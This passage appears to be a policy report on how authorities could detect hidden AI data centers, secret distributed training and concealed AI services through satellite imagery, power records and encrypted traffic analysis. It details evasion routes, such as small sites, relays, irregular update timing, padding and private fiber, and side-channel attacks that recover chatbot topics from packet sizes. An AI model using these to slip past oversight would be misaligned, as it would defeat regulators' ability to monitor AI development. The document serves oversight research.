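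Misidentifying equipment can cause much bigger errors. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for the building. The cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

How much computing speed a site gets from its power depends on which chips it uses. At the ratios in the table above, 100 MW would support about 48,000 H100-equivalents with Horinger's hardware but 124,000 with Abilene's. If Epoch AI does not know the type of chip, it infers it from the chips the owner had at the time. An authority might not know who owns a secret site, in which case it could not use this method.

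Images can also show whether a building is running. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, the researchers looked for the colored streaks that moving fans leave in an image and for water vapor above the cooling towers. In March 2026 they saw vapor at one building but not at another, which still had a crane over it. They concluded that the second building was not yet fully running. By May some of its fans were turning and there were cars outside. The campus also has a zone without the cooling capacity typical of AI, so images can sometimes distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one.

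Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, which is usually more than it does use. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, so an authority still needs meter readings to tell how heavily the chips are used.

### Comparing images with company announcements

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that also studies nuclear sites from satellite images, tried the method on two data centers. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not fully independent of that project.

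The first was a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. What looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

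The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026. An authority that relied on the first announcement would have expected working chips more than a year too early.

The second case was xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. The utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published figure of 300 MW, but it is much too wide to reveal an extra 5 MW.

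The images did reveal another kind of undeclared equipment, gas turbines. Photographs from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 of them, although according to the study xAI's permits covered only 15. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12. This suggests that images could help an authority compare a site with its declaration. However, local people already knew about Colossus, and someone had commissioned the flight specifically to photograph it.

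### Finding an unknown site

Nearly all these measurements began with a known location or at least a county. An authority looking for a secret site has to search a much larger area without knowing what the building looks like. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers without a known location. It warns that even very large ones may look too generic to recognize, and considers automatic detection mostly conceptual for now.

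Cost is one obstacle to searching a whole country with satellite images. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The mainland United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so a single set of images would cost at least $120 million. A government with its own satellites would not pay that, but its analysts would still have to examine the images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to show land clearing and large new buildings, but their ten-meter pixels are much too coarse to show a cooling fan.

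The cluster in the worked example might not need a new building. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s take up at least 4,000 square meters, plus 1,000 for cooling. At that ratio, the cluster's 3,200 would need about 800 square meters including cooling, or eight pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. Each of the seven cooling towers in Omaha could remove the heat from about six such clusters. The smaller cooling units that this cluster needs would look normal on many factories and office buildings.

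Thermal images record heat directly, and Wasil and colleagues considered them especially promising for finding concealed data centers. Commercial thermal images are improving. The HotSat-2 satellite, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, can show details 3.5 meters across. At that resolution, the cooling equipment for 3,200 chips would cover about 13 pixels, which may be enough to show up as a warm patch.

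A warm patch in a thermal image does not show what produced the heat. A factory that uses 5 MW may give off most of it as heat, and an ordinary data center certainly does. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research, and it is too early to give a detection or false-positive rate. For now, thermal images are probably most useful for checking whether a suspected site is operating. Wasil and colleagues warn that an operator might hide the cooling.

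### How large a site can stay hidden

Epoch AI argues that large sites can be found because the cooling equipment they need is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. These claims are compatible, since the largest sites use more than 100 times as much power as such a cluster.

For sites of several hundred megawatts, Epoch AI is probably right. Such a site needs a great deal of cooling and either a large grid connection or its own power plant. For the largest sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years, which gives an authority many chances to notice. But most of the owners were not trying to hide their sites, so the project does not test how well the method works against an owner who is.

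Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reveal clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which means roughly 15 MW of IT power if the chips are H100s. With the chips at Abilene, the same power would support about 18,000 H100-equivalents. If sites are detected by their visible cooling, the largest cluster that can go unnoticed will keep growing as chips become more efficient.

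Scher and Thiergart are right that satellites are unreliable for finding clusters of a few thousand chips. They also consider a 6 MW load too small to help find secret data centers, which is reasonable for a foreign government without access to meter readings. A domestic regulator is in a much better position because it could start with about 3,000 sites and rule out most of them using records that utilities already keep. Nobody has yet tried this for AI chips, and the search would also have to include ordinary data centers.

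An operator could also divide a training run among smaller sites. Each site would then draw less power, but the sites would have to exchange data over a network, and an authority could look for that traffic.

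## What internet traffic shows about AI training

Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, but an internet provider or an intelligence agency can still learn something from flow records. What these records reveal about AI training depends mostly on how many sites are involved. A training run at one site needs hardly any outside traffic, while sites that train a model together must exchange data throughout the run.

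### What a flow record contains

According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), a flow record can include the sending and receiving IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), the protocol, and the size and duration of the flow. A record might show that one address sent 2 GB to another in three minutes. Encryption does not hide these details, but sending traffic through a relay hides the final destination, because the record gives the relay's address instead.

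Storing every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, would give more detail but cost too much on a large network. CESNET3, which connects public and research institutions across the Czech Republic, has about half a million users a day. According to *CESNET-TimeSeries24* (2024), its operator collects flow records with probes on every line to a neighboring network. The probes cover all traffic between customers and other networks, but they miss traffic between two customers of the same network.

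An authority therefore needs records from a point that the traffic passes through. The company that provides a site's internet connection can log all the traffic on it. A long-distance carrier can log only the traffic that takes its routes, and an agency that watches international cables would miss data sent between two cities in the same country. If an owner connects its buildings with private fiber, internet providers have no record of that traffic.

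Many providers also sample their traffic, typically recording between one packet in 100 and one in 5,000, according to *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (2026). Sampling misses most small connections, but providers can still estimate the size of large ones. A 2 GB transfer takes about 1.3 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so a router that samples one in 1,000 records about 1,300. The provider can then estimate the transfer's size with a typical error of 3%, or 6% if it samples one in 5,000. A connection of ten packets has only a 1% chance of appearing in the records when the router samples one in 1,000.

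Timing is less exact because a monitoring system usually creates a record when a connection ends or, for a long connection, after a fixed interval. If the interval is a few minutes, bursts of traffic 20 minutes apart would still be visible, but bursts a few seconds apart would merge.

### Training at one site

The text used to train a language model is small compared with what a data center's connection can carry. Fifteen trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each come to 60 terabytes. A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 GB a second, so it could deliver all of that text in about 80 minutes. The chips could then train the model for months without receiving more data from outside.

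*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a real run of about this size, which the open-development project Marin began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and Marin plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. That takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU limit. The training text is about 72 TB, which would need only about 74 megabits per second (Mbit/s) if it arrived evenly over 90 days. At 2 bytes per parameter, the finished model is about 1 TB, which a 100 Gbit/s link can carry in under 90 seconds.

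Nearly all the traffic of a training run passes between the chips. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force, cites an estimate that 32 machines training a small language model exchanged about 87 GB in the first step. A full run has many thousands of steps. This traffic has a recognizable rhythm, with a few large flows that start and stop almost together. But only someone with access to the cluster's own network can observe it because, as Fressancourt and colleagues write, centralized training "does not need to touch the Internet".

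An authority can therefore learn very little about a single hidden cluster from outside traffic. A building with 3,200 busy H100s may exchange no more data with the outside than an ordinary office. A download of 60 TB could be training text, but it could also be a backup, a film archive or scientific data. Training on images and video would produce more traffic because they take up far more space than text, but many video companies produce similar traffic. An authority would expect to find nothing unusual whether or not a cluster was there, so finding nothing should not reassure it.

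### Why separate sites have to communicate

In the most common form of distributed training, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data. The copies gradually drift apart. To prevent this, each site periodically sends the others an update, which contains the changes it has made to the parameters. All the sites average these updates and continue from the same model. The average traffic that each site sends is:

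average traffic = size of an update ÷ time between updates

Ordinary internet connections are too slow for sites to exchange full model updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way, over home connections that upload 60 Mbit/s, would take about 5,000 years.

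Developers have greatly reduced the traffic by having sites take many training steps between exchanges and by compressing the updates. A site can send only the largest changes, in shortened form, and add the rest to later updates.

Covenant-72B is probably the largest run of this kind completed in public. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or a twentieth of the EU limit. Each participant, or peer, had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. On average, about 17 peers contributed to each round of training, and the maximum was 20.

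In each round, the peers trained for 20 minutes, completing 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. A full update would have been about 290 GB, at 4 bytes per parameter. The peers sent only one value in 64 and used 14 bits for each instead of 32, which made the update 146 times smaller, or about 2 GB. The table shows how much each change lowers the average upload. Only the last row describes what the peers did.

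| Method | Size of update | Time between updates | Average upload per peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update after every step | 290 GB | 40 seconds | 58 Gbit/s |
| Full update after 30 steps | 290 GB | 21 minutes | 1.8 Gbit/s |
| Compressed update after 30 steps | 2 GB | 21 minutes | 12.5 Mbit/s |

Traffic of 58 Gbit/s would stand out on almost any connection outside a data center, but 12.5 Mbit/s is less than a quarter of the upload speed of an average American home connection.

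Each peer downloaded much more than it uploaded, because it needed the updates of all the contributors. With 17 to 20 contributors, each peer's downloads averaged about 210 to 250 Mbit/s, or more than 2 TB a day, which is a lot for a home or a small office. But other designs need less downloading, so an authority could not count on finding this much traffic.

The peers also had no direct connections to one another. Each uploaded its updates to a storage service run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and downloaded the others' updates from there. Flow records from a peer's provider would therefore show large transfers to and from Cloudflare, which has many other customers, but would not identify the other peers.

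Other runs produce different traffic patterns. In mid-2026 the company Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 parts, so that no single computer had to hold all of it. *Orion-100B*, the company's own account by Cruz, says the run used 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers. The computers passed intermediate results directly to one another, so the traffic would have been more continuous than Covenant's bursts, and a detector that looks for a burst every 20 minutes could miss it. Macrocosmos stopped after two days because of the cost. The model had been trained on only 1.1 billion tokens by then, so the run took less than 10^21 FLOP.

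Large companies can avoid the public internet. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. The networking company DriveNets reports linking two clusters over 83 kilometers of leased or private fiber at 111.2 terabits per second. The trade publication StorageReview says the operator of this service aims it partly at customers who need more power than one site can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

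Internet providers would have no flow records of traffic on such links. But the sites are large enough to find by their power use and cooling, and someone has to lease or lay the cable. If an authority suspects that two large sites are being used together, the fiber contract is likely to be better evidence than internet records.

### Rahman's rating of traffic monitoring

Rahman's paper, which was on the program of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most detailed assessment of whether an authority could catch secret distributed training. Rahman concludes that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training runs while keeping each site too small to need registering. Rahman also rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone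 else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Limits on bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Chip registry that also checks locations | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
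| Registration limit on memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because encryption lets an authority see only the volume and routes of the traffic. Each site can operate within the average American connection speed of 310 Mbit/s for downloads and 57 Mbit/s for uploads. Operators could also vary the timing of the traffic or send it through intermediaries. Most higher-rated measures depend on things that are harder to disguise, such as the extra chips and staff that distributed training needs.

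A Covenant peer uploading at 12.5 Mbit/s around the clock sends about 135 GB a day, far more than most homes. Comparing that rate with the speed of a home connection obscures the difference, because a connection's speed is the most it can carry and few households use all of it for long. An internet provider could use steady, heavy uploading to narrow a search, although security cameras, backup systems and file servers can produce it too.

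The ratings are also judgments rather than test results. Rahman says more research is needed to establish whether any method of detecting training from traffic can work, but expects evaders to have the advantage. The "high" rating for bandwidth limits is hard to reconcile with the main text, which describes them as probably ineffective because determined developers could get around them too easily. The rating may be based on the assumption that an authority could enforce the limits.

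The finding about evasion rests on the simulator discussed earlier. Rahman extends its results to models 10 to 300 times larger than those in the underlying experiments and to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B provided a partial check. Its peers spent 94.5% of their time computing, as the simulator predicted, but they compressed their updates far more than the simulator's original setting of 16 times, so Rahman raised the setting to 150 times.

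Some of the simulator's assumptions favor the evader. It assumes that the developer has enough good training data to avoid repeating any, which at the largest scales means tens of trillions of tokens. It assumes too that the developer will keep the operation running for up to two years, although each month gives an informant or inspector another chance to expose it. The simulator also ignores delays from sites that finish late, but Rahman argues that existing techniques can deal with these.

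The main unknown is how efficient very large distributed runs would be. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures quite uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. That seems right, since the limits in the draft treaty and the EU's Act are much closer than California's to what developers have already done in public. Rahman also notes that the extra cost makes this kind of training unattractive today, so a developer would need a strong reason, such as a ban, to attempt it.

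### How quickly open networks are growing

Secret distributed training and decentralized training could both weaken compute limits. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates at several sites, and "decentralized" for training in which many participants contribute their own computers without a central coordinator. Rahman mostly considers a single developer with a large budget, whereas Epoch AI's study of training over the internet is about decentralized networks.

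Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold each year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading companies. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs still used only about a thousandth as much compute as the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

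Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. It estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on two earlier projects that pooled many people's computers, Folding@home (protein research) and Bitcoin. Epoch AI thinks that the technology could support a training run as large as today's biggest, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for one this decade.

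Training over the internet also lowers a model's quality. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight lowered quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

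This is reassuring for a regulator concerned only with the most advanced models, but less so for one enforcing a fixed compute limit. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the peak computing speed of Folding@home could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU limit. If the compute used in runs like Covenant-72B grew 20-fold a year, it would reach the EU limit by about spring 2027. Orion-100B doesn't show that growth is continuing at that rate, because although it had more parameters than Covenant-72B, it used less than 1% of the compute.

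Such networks recruit in public, though, so an authority hardly needs flow records to find them. Anyone with suitable chips, including an investigator, could join Covenant-72B, and a public blockchain recorded at least 70 participants. A private network whose operator wants to hide it is harder to find.

### False alarms in a search of every line

To find a private network from traffic alone, an authority would need a detector that can distinguish training from other internet traffic. Research on this has barely begun. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) studied federated learning, in which several devices train a model together without sharing their data. They trained two types of small model, one typically used for images and one for sequences, and tried to identify each type by the size, direction and timing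 of its packets. Their best method classified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two others classified 22 correctly.

These results are weak evidence about searching real internet traffic for AI training, because all the devices were simulated on a single computer. With only 23 recordings, even a method that is wrong 12% of the time has a 5% chance of making no mistakes.

The same researchers and three colleagues then ran a more realistic test over Wi-Fi with three different devices (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025, *FLARE*). Their detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was over 98% when the traffic came only from model types it had been trained on, but fell to at most 91% when unfamiliar types were included. The researchers recorded the traffic at the Wi-Fi access point, where they could see every packet, and knew which device had sent it. A provider with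 sampled flow records would have much less information.

Detectors that use flow records to find malware or intrusions give an idea of realistic error rates. *An Identity and Interaction Based Network Forensic Analysis* (2025) lists several, including one that caught 90% of cases with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and another that caught 95% with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms if it searched a whole country. Suppose 100 million internet lines include 1,000 hidden nodes (small sites that train a model together), and a detector catches 99% of the nodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent lines. It would find 990 nodes and produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged lines would be nodes. This happens because innocent lines are 100,000 times as common as nodes, while the detector is only 990 times as likely to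 flag a node as an innocent line. The table compares this search with others, including one limited to the addresses that a suspected site has been in contact with.

| Lines searched | Hidden nodes among them | False-positive rate | Nodes found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
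| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 500 contacts of a suspected site | 20 | 5% | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| 500 contacts of a suspected site | 20 | 0.1% | 20 | About 0.5 | 98% |

Officials who checked 100 flagged lines every working day would need about four years to check 100,000 false alarms. Reducing the false alarms to 1,000 would require a detector that wrongly flags only one innocent line in 100,000, a rate one hundredth of the lowest among the malware detectors above.

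The authority might not have to check every flag, however. If 1% of the flagged lines are hidden nodes, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and that one might lead to the rest. But the authority would investigate about 297 innocent customers, and the estimate assumes a detector that nobody has built. If the detector's real false-positive rate were 1%, the authority would have to check about 3,000 lines for the same chance.

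### Starting from a suspected site

Traffic records are much more useful once an authority has found one site by other means, such as a tip or a missing chip. It can then ask the site's internet provider which addresses the site has exchanged data with, and check which of them have similar traffic. As the last two rows of the table show, even a mediocre detector can produce a manageable list from 500 addresses. Its false-positive rate may be higher among these addresses than in a general search, because they could include other companies that transfer large files for ordinary reasons.

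There is good evidence that incomplete records can be enough for this. The Tor study mentioned above looked at onion services, which are websites hidden inside a network that passes traffic through several relays to conceal who is communicating with whom. The researchers first worked out how an internet provider could compile a list of addresses that might belong to onion services. Using real Tor traffic, they then found that sampled flow records for those addresses were enough to identify the services effectively. Rahman is right that intermediaries make tracing harder, but this result suggests that it is still possible for an observer with a good list of candidates. The researchers did not test AI training, where the traffic may look quite different.

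To find a run like Covenant-72B, the authority could look for lines that upload about 2 GB at nearly the same time every 21 minutes. Two lines could easily match once by coincidence, but 50 matches in a row would be hard to explain innocently unless both lines run the same scheduled backup. This pattern is less useful if the sites exchange updates rarely or at irregular times. Kryś and colleagues point out that an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and that operators could wait longer to obscure the pattern.

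If the sites exchange data through a storage company, as Covenant's peers did, the first site's traffic leads only to that company. The authority then needs the company's records of who else used the same files. Kryś and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with structuring, in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud providers. They think monitoring data volumes and IP addresses might reveal structuring, but expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information.

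MIRI suggests that a physical inspection of one node could uncover evidence connecting it to the rest of the network, even if the operator has disguised the traffic. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites. It makes sense to examine the traffic records before visiting the first site, since its operator may shut down or move the others once inspectors arrive.

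A domestic regulator intrudes much less by asking one provider about one suspected customer than by monitoring 100 million lines. A foreign agency may have only sampled records from a few international cables, which could confirm a link between clusters in two countries but would often miss links within one country. Neither authority can expect traffic records to reveal a cluster that trains alone. The records should be more useful for finding a hidden AI service, because users' requests and the service's answers have to cross a network.

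## What internet traffic shows about a hidden AI service

An AI service with outside users has to receive requests and send back answers for as long as it operates, so it can't avoid internet traffic as easily as a training run at one site can. But so far researchers have mostly shown that they can tell one kind of AI traffic from another, which is much easier than finding an unknown AI service.

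### Outside users and internal use

If a developer runs a model only for its own use, the traffic can stay inside the building. The model could spend months writing and testing code there while the staff read the results on site. The same thing happens on a small scale in offices. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI programs that employees use without permission, points out that a model running on the employee's own computer produces no external traffic.

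An organization with several offices is an intermediate case. Its staff may reach the model over private fiber or through an encrypted tunnel that combines everyone's traffic. At most, an internet provider would see two offices exchanging data, as most companies' offices do.

This gap is serious because a developer with a lot to hide may not want to sell access to its model. Other ways of overseeing inference don't fill the gap. Ansari found that 15 of 20 proposed mechanisms are based on technology already in commercial use, but this finding holds only if the organization running the model cooperates.

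### What a reply looks like

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and most chatbots send the words as the model produces them so the user can read along. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes how the user's request goes to the server as a single message, the server passes it to the model, and the tokens come back in order. The resulting network traffic is a short burst toward the server, a pause, and then a long series of small packets back to the user.

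*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) measured this pattern for ten small models. The median request was 78 to 1,388 bytes, depending on the type of task. Reply packets typically arrived 19 to 52 milliseconds apart, depending on the model.

Encryption hides the words but not their length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that the usual encryption for web traffic adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so a longer word makes a longer packet.

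An AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser to complete a task, produces less even traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded conversations with custom versions of ChatGPT. A web search produced one burst during the search and another during the summary. A request for an image produced some text, a wait and then a large transfer. Conversations without tools were fairly uniform. OpenAI runs these tools on its own servers. A hidden service that did the same would contact search engines and other websites while its user waited, so an authority could look for that traffic too.

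### Why volume is a poor clue

Text takes up very little space. If a service sends a million replies at once, each at 50 tokens a second and 4 bytes a token, the total is:

1,000,000 × 50 × 4 bytes = 200 MB per second = 1.6 Gbit/s

A high-definition video stream takes about 5 Mbit/s, so a website streaming video to 320 people sends as much data as this AI service does when sending text to a million users.

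The 3,200 H100s in the worked example could not serve that many. Running a model that uses 23 billion parameters per token, like Marin's, they would generate about 27 million tokens a second at 40% utilization, which is optimistic for inference. That is enough for 550,000 simultaneous replies, or 0.9 Gbit/s of text. A model that used ten times as many parameters per token would produce a tenth as much text on the same chips, so a more capable model may well produce less traffic.

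The real volume is higher because every packet also carries addresses and other data. If each token traveled in its own packet of 200 bytes, a million replies would take 80 Gbit/s. Some software adds far more. When Weiss and colleagues examined ChatGPT's website, each message repeated the whole reply up to that point. A 500-token reply contains about 2 kilobytes (kB) of text, but sending it this way takes about 500 kB. An authority that knew only the volume could therefore misjudge the number of replies by a factor of more than 100.

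### Studies that recognize AI use

Four studies have tested how much an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted AI traffic. They focused mainly on users' privacy, so they tested whether the eavesdropper could tell what people were discussing or which service they were using.

| Study | What the researchers tried to recognize | Where they recorded traffic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | The words and topic of a reply | User's side of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot | Topic correct for 53% of opening passages |
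| McDonald and Bar Or | Whether a conversation was about money laundering | Cloud computers that sent the questions | No false alarms for 17 of 28 models when finding 20% of cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of 50 custom GPTs someone was using | Computers running automated browsers | F1 score of 0.866 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of ten models was answering | User's side of the researchers' own server | 97.7% balanced accuracy |

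Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from the packet sizes, then trained two language models to turn a series of lengths back into sentences. In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the method reconstructed 27% of the opening passages very closely and got the topic right in 53%. Opening passages are often formulaic, which makes them easier to reconstruct. The test also used saved replies, so the token lengths contained no network errors. The researchers then demonstrated the method on live traffic, after filtering it by the service's known IP addresses.

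McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version to the models 100 times, mixed with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the topic, their detector could find 20% of those conversations for 17 models without flagging any unrelated ones.

That projection is uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. With a set of that size, a single false alarm lowers the projected precision to 10.5% when the detector finds half the cases, which is the value the paper gives for four models. Zero false alarms in 2,300 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.13%, which would mean 13 false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations and a precision below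 2%. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading.

Zhang and colleagues called their method AgentPrint. They collected 7,311 recordings of the 50 custom GPTs, counted the packets and bytes in short intervals, and trained a neural network on the counts. When they added recordings of 166 other GPTs, the F1 score fell only slightly, to 0.848. But they designed the prompts to make each GPT use its special functions, and they discarded short replies that used no tools. They also assumed the user talked to one GPT at a time and did nothing else online.

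Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 conversations. The most useful clue to a model's identity was how the data was divided into bursts. Burst sizes alone identified the right model 87% of the time, averaged over the models, compared with 23% for the total volume of the reply and 10% for guessing.

Accuracy was 92% with 20 models, but in a separate test it fell from 93% to 70% when the researchers added instructions around the prompts. They conclude that the method recognizes a whole installation, including its server software, not just the model. An authority that had recorded a model on one company's servers could therefore fail to recognize the same model elsewhere. A related test suggests how much accuracy might fall. The researchers trained a detector to identify which of ten types of task a team of AI agents was doing. It was right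 83% of the time for teams organized like those in its training data, but 52% of the time for teams organized differently.

### Defenses that providers have adopted

In March 2024, Cloudflare responded to the work of Weiss and colleagues by adding text of random length to each message. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their findings in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defenses that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding, as Cloudflare had. Other providers, which McDonald and Bar Or do not name, declined to act or never responded.

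The defenses help, but none gives complete protection. McDonald and Bar Or measured how well the attack worked against each defense, using a score that combines precision and recall (the share of real cases found) and is 100% for a perfect detector. In tests on GPT-4o mini, random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic. GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested.

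These measures are meant to hide what a conversation is about, and they do less to hide that one side is an AI, because a padded reply still arrives at the speed the model generates it. But a detector that relies on exact packet sizes will need retraining whenever a provider changes its padding. The operator of a hidden service could also send each answer only when it is complete, instead of streaming it, which would look much like a slow web page. Two of Google's Gemini models came close to this in McDonald and Bar Or's recordings, sending about 55 tokens at a time, and the detector performed poorly on both.

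### From known services to an unknown server

None of the four studies tested whether a detector could tell AI traffic from ordinary internet traffic. Even the 166 additional GPTs in Zhang and colleagues' test were AI services. Nobody therefore knows how often these methods would flag an innocent server, which is the figure that matters most in a search where innocent servers greatly outnumber hidden ones.

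Many ordinary services send small packets at a steady rate, including voice calls, online games and financial price feeds. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about programs on office computers. They argue that any AI agent could have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. They tested two simple rules based only on what programs did and whether they had a connection, and both rules flagged every twin.

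Their own detector flagged none of the twins, because it also checked whether the remote service was on a list of known AI services. A hidden service would not be on such a list. But the rules they tested ignored packet timing, which might still separate an AI agent from its twin.

Another difference is that the researchers recorded traffic close to the user, mostly one conversation at a time, whereas an authority looking for a server would see thousands at once. The server's internet provider could separate them if each user connected directly, but many services use a content-delivery network, a company that handles connections for many websites. The provider might then see only a few long connections to that company, each carrying many replies. The address visible on the user's side also belongs to the delivery company. Canale and Soulis could link such a connection to an AI provider only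 for the one to five minutes that the user's computer stored the name it had looked up.

Sampled flow records would lose most of the remaining detail. If a 500-token reply takes 500 packets and the provider samples one packet in 1,000, it has only about a 40% chance of recording any part of the reply, and the reply's timing pattern would be lost. The server's overall traffic would still be visible, because 10,000 simultaneous replies at 50 packets a second would produce about 500 sampled packets every second. From these, the provider could tell that the server sends mostly small packets to many addresses, which is also true of a game server.

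### What research on residential proxies suggests

Finding a hidden AI service is similar to finding a residential proxy, a home device that relays other people's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. In both cases, an internet provider has to pick out unusual machines from encrypted traffic. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues studied EarnApp, a proxy program from Bright Data, in *Beyond RTT*. Over 15 months they collected 900 GB of traffic with more than 110,000 proxy connections. Their method identified devices running EarnApp with over 98% precision and recall.

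Earlier proxy detectors looked for a mismatch between two measures of delay, which arises because the real user is farther away than the proxy. Ali and colleagues found that a proxy could cut this method's recall from 99% to 8% by changing when it sent its packets. Their own method compares the traffic entering and leaving a device, since a proxy has to pass on what it receives. Its F1 score stayed above 92% even when they simulated several kinds of evasion.

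This is encouraging, but Ali and colleagues had an easier task than an authority would. They could install EarnApp and record as many examples of its traffic as they liked, whereas an authority has no sample from a service it hasn't found. They also ran the program on a simulated phone, with automated browsing as the background traffic. They acknowledge that real homes have more varied devices and applications, so the error rates on a live network could be higher.

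The comparison suggests looking for a signal that an AI service cannot easily change. Response time is a better candidate than the ratio of incoming to outgoing data, which varies because a ten-word question can produce a long answer. McDonald and Bar Or note that the time a model takes is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it generates. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about ten seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 20, even if the service sends nothing until the end. Few ordinary servers would show such a close link between delay and response length. Padding and random delays would weaken the link, and so would models that reason at length before answering, because users may never receive most of the reasoning tokens.

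### What could be tried

As with open training networks, an investigator can sign up for a service that is open to the public. Traffic matters more for a service with a closed group of users, such as government agencies or selected companies.

As with training, traffic analysis is most promising for checking a server that an authority already suspects, for example because it is at a site with unexplained electricity use. Where the law allows, the server's internet provider could record the size and time of every packet, but not its contents, for about an hour. Investigators could then look for short requests followed by slow, steady replies, and for delays that grow with the length of the answer. This would probably work against a service that streams its replies directly to users, but would be much less reliable against one that sends complete answers through a content delivery company.

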